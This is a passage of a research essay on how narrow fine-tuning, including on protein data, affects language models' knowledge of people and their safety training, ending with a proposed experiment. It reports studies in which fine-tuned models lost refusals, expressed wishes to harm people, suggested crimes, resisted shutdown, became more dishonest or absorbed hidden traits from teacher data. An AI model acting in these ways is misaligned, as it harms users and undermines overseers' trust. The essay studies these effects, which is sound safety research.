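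Neither study measured what the models knew about people. Folding and docking scores measure only the quality of a structure or a molecule. A network could keep all its knowledge of false beliefs without predicting folds any better, or lose it all and still predict them better because it had kept a good way of matching items. When Lu and colleagues write of knowledge that does not survive, they mean knowledge that helps with folding.

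### What models forget

RumiFold's developers tried to preserve its English. Throughout training they mixed in ordinary conversations from a set of 823,000 whose replies the original Qwen had rewritten. The model still scored much lower than the original on four general tests, by 14 percentage points on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects), 17 on school science questions, 19 on TruthfulQA and 21 on mathematical word problems.

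All this happened without any change to the original weights, so a model can lose the use of an ability while its adapter is active even though the weights behind that ability are intact. Some of the loss has nothing to do with proteins. When Lu and colleagues trained the same adapters on the conversations alone, the model lost between 4 and 9 points on the four tests, though they scored it slightly differently. They later fine-tuned RumiFold to describe proteins in English, and its loss on the mathematical problems shrank from 21 points to 13. Protein descriptions teach very little arithmetic, so the model was probably regaining the use of an ability it already had.

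None of the four tests measures theory of mind. TruthfulQA comes closest, because many people would answer its questions with a popular misconception. But a model passes by giving the true answer and doesn't have to identify what anyone believes.

Not every model forgets in this way. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting in models trained further on clinical text, and small gains on some general tests in German. But clinical text is written by people about people, so predicting it still requires most of what a model learned earlier.

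The one relevant test of theory of mind is *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave the language model OLMo 2 false-belief problems at different points in its training. A late stage of training meant to add specialised knowledge did not meaningfully change its scores. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test, but the specialised material was still largely written text, so we can infer little from the result about the effects of training on billions of amino acids.

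Researchers have studied safety training more often and found it fragile. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless datasets of mathematical problems, film-review sentiment or code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether the cause was the content of the new data or the process of fine-tuning. Models trained on human-written answers became much more harmful than models trained on their own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the increase. If that holds more widely, fine-tuning on protein sequences should be especially damaging to safety training, since they look nothing like a chat model's usual output.

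A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognise them as harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can retain information about harmfulness after its behaviour becomes unsafe. Knowledge about people could remain in the same way, so a model that no longer answers questions about Sally's false belief might still represent what Sally believes.

### Characters that narrow training brings out

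Some kinds of narrow training bring out an unintended human character in a model rather than making it forget people. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called the effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, mathematics and science. For each subject they trained one model on correct answers and others on incorrect ones, and only the incorrect answers caused the effect. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

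The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model only by rewarding each wrong answer, with no examples to copy. This reward carries very little information, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it works because the model already contains a representation of such a character. After the insecure-code training, just 200 harmless examples removed the effect.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterwards, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.

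*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the character is already in the model before any harmful training. Nadaf first identified a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's activations that seemed to represent personas. Blocking these directions during harmful training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented learning more generally. The model had also already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from human writing.

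These results apply only partly to scientific models. In every case the training data were answers to requests, and a bad answer is evidence about the sort of person who would give it. An amino-acid sequence has no speaker whose character a model could infer. Even when the data are answers, the effect depends on their source. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that people had produced naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

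*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that what a model learns in one role spreads more widely if that role resembles its default one. In one test, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks while it played a "playful mentor", and a measure of how far the cheating stayed within that role was 18.5 points. When they first trained the mentor to respond like the model's default character, the figure fell to about zero. Bare sequences are very different from a chat model's default role. But RumiFold and NatureLM also learn from scientific questions with answers, and systematic errors in those answers would be closer to the bad-advice experiments than errors in a protein database.

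Another result from 2025 involves data that look much more like a scientific table. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and that the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The names contain no malice or argument, but they come from a particular period, and a network trained on old books can infer a good deal about someone who uses them, much as Andreas's network did about the people who wrote its toy encyclopedia.

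Some scientific data could carry a similar clue. C2S-Scale is trained on lists of gene names, and biologists sometimes change the names. In 2020, the committee that names human genes replaced MARCH1 with MARCHF1, partly because spreadsheets kept turning the old name into a date. A language model trained on lists that used only old names might write as if it were 2015. Nobody has tested this, and it couldn't happen to a model like scGPT, which wasn't trained on any text from 2015. Amino-acid sequences provide even less of a clue, because biologists have used the same 20 letters for decades.

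Developers can't rely on reading the data to spot such effects. Ye and colleagues used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 prompts and responses, that look ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of these datasets correctly predicted a behaviour that the training would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues also mention an accidental case, in which a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest and Anthropic discovered this only after release. All 6,575 datasets consist of written instructions and replies, so these results don't show what training on a set of molecules would do either.

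Harmless technical training can also make a model less consistent in the characters it plays. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four large models play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each. They measured consistency within a character as the inverse of the spread in its repeated answers. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, the harmless control. A 60% fall means that the spread grew to about two and a half times its original size.

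Even the models trained on insecure code showed no detectable loss on MMLU. A laboratory that tested only general knowledge after scientific training could therefore miss a large change in how its model portrays people. The models still played the characters, though less steadily, so they had not lost everything they had learned about people.

### Traits carried by numbers

Scientific data might carry a trait between models even if nothing in the data refers to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this kind of transfer, which they call subliminal learning. They told one language model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than before.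 The transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change Δ, which includes its love of owls. Let f(θ) be the outputs of a model with weights θ on the number task, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of f at θ₀. The teacher's outputs are then approximately f(θ₀) + JΔ. If the student reduces its squared distance from those outputs, its first step is

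s = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δᵀs = η ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any task at all therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

This argument covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where transfer also occurs. The effect is therefore not confined to language models, but a digit classifier has no preferences, such as a liking for owls, to transfer.

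*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later found that a shared start helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. The study compared students with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students beat every control, and the typical student's probability of naming the animal rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% beat every control, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

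Researchers also disagree about whether the effect occurs when all the weights are trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that it depends on the adapter's rank and disappears when all the weights change. It also depended heavily on the prompt. In one test, a student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all the weights training. They used a model with 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues used models with 4 and 7 billion, so both results may be right for the models tested.

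Student models may pick up something weaker than a preference from their teacher. In Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of their answers, compared with 39% for students of a teacher that hated cats and 8% for the original model. The students had mostly learned to mention cats, though liking transferred better for some other traits, such as the colour crimson. Training on numbers also changed how the students represented unrelated photographs, so what a model learns from one kind of data can affect how it handles another.

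Natural proteins cannot carry a trait in this way, because no language model wrote them. The danger would come from synthetic data. If a language model designed a million molecules and a laboratory trained a second copy of the same base model on them, the conditions would resemble those Cloud and colleagues studied, with molecules in place of numbers. RumiFold's training was already a mild version of this. The original Qwen wrote the replies in its practice conversations, so any subliminal effect would tend to keep RumiFold's character close to Qwen's.

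### A before-and-after experiment

None of these studies tested how well the same model understood people before and after it was trained on data about proteins, molecules or weather. On safety, *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares how general chat models and molecule-trained models respond to hazardous requests, but whether a model refuses depends on its habits as well as on what it has learned about people.

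The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take one open language model and prepare five versions.

| Version | Starting weights | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Language model | None |
| Adapter | Language model | Proteins, with the original weights frozen |
| Full | Language model | Proteins, with all weights changing |
| Text control | Language model | Ordinary text, with all weights changing |
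| Scratch | Random | Proteins, with all weights changing |

The text control is there because any further training can damage a model, as the secure-code models and RumiFold's practice conversations showed. The version trained from scratch provides the lower baseline because it was never trained on natural language.

Each version would take the same tests at several points during training. The tests would include newly written false-belief stories, a questionnaire answered in different characters, and harmful requests that a model should refuse. Some stories should have the same form but no people in them, such as a puzzle about which valve feeds which tank. If a model fails those too, it has lost the ability to follow a story, which is different from losing its knowledge of minds.

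The researchers would also probe each version for what a character believes and what is true in the story, and examine it with emotion vectors like those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They should apply the original model's probes unchanged and then train new ones. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the model has kept the information but now stores it differently. They should use the scratch version as a baseline for the new probes, for the same reason that probes of the chemical models needed an untrained network.

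Running the adapter version with its adapter switched off is only a check on the setup, since the results must match the original model's exactly. With the adapter on, if the probes still detect Sally's belief but the model answers wrongly, the information is still in the model but isn't being used to answer.

For the full version, failed probes would not settle the matter, because knowledge can be in the weights without showing up in the activations. A relearning test could help. The researchers would train the full and scratch versions on the same English stories and count how many each needs to reach a chosen score on the false-belief problems. The saving is

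S = 1 − n_full / n_scratch.

Suppose the scratch version needs 1,000,000 stories and the full version needs 20,000. The saving is then 0.98, so much of what the model had learned about agents must have survived the protein training. A saving near zero would suggest that the training had overwritten it.

However, most of a large saving might come from retained knowledge of English rather than of psychology. To test this, the researchers could retrain the model on only one kind of story, such as stories about moved objects, and then test it on jealousy, flattery and bluffing. If those abilities also returned, the model is unlikely to have learned them from the new stories. The valve-and-tank puzzles would also help show how much of the recovery was a general return of reading ability.

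The researchers should also vary the amount of protein training. In the folding experiments, the benefit of text pretraining disappeared somewhere between 4,000 and 16,000 updates. Knowledge of people might disappear over the same period or last much longer, and a single test at the end would not show which. The researchers should also train some versions with ordinary conversations mixed in, as RumiFold's developers did, since many real scientific models will have to talk to their users.

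The experiment would need relatively little compute. In *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to write protein structures as strings of special symbols. Each version trained on 2 billion tokens in about ten hours, using eight processors. At that rate, the four versions that need training would take less than two days. The tests of what they know about people already exist.
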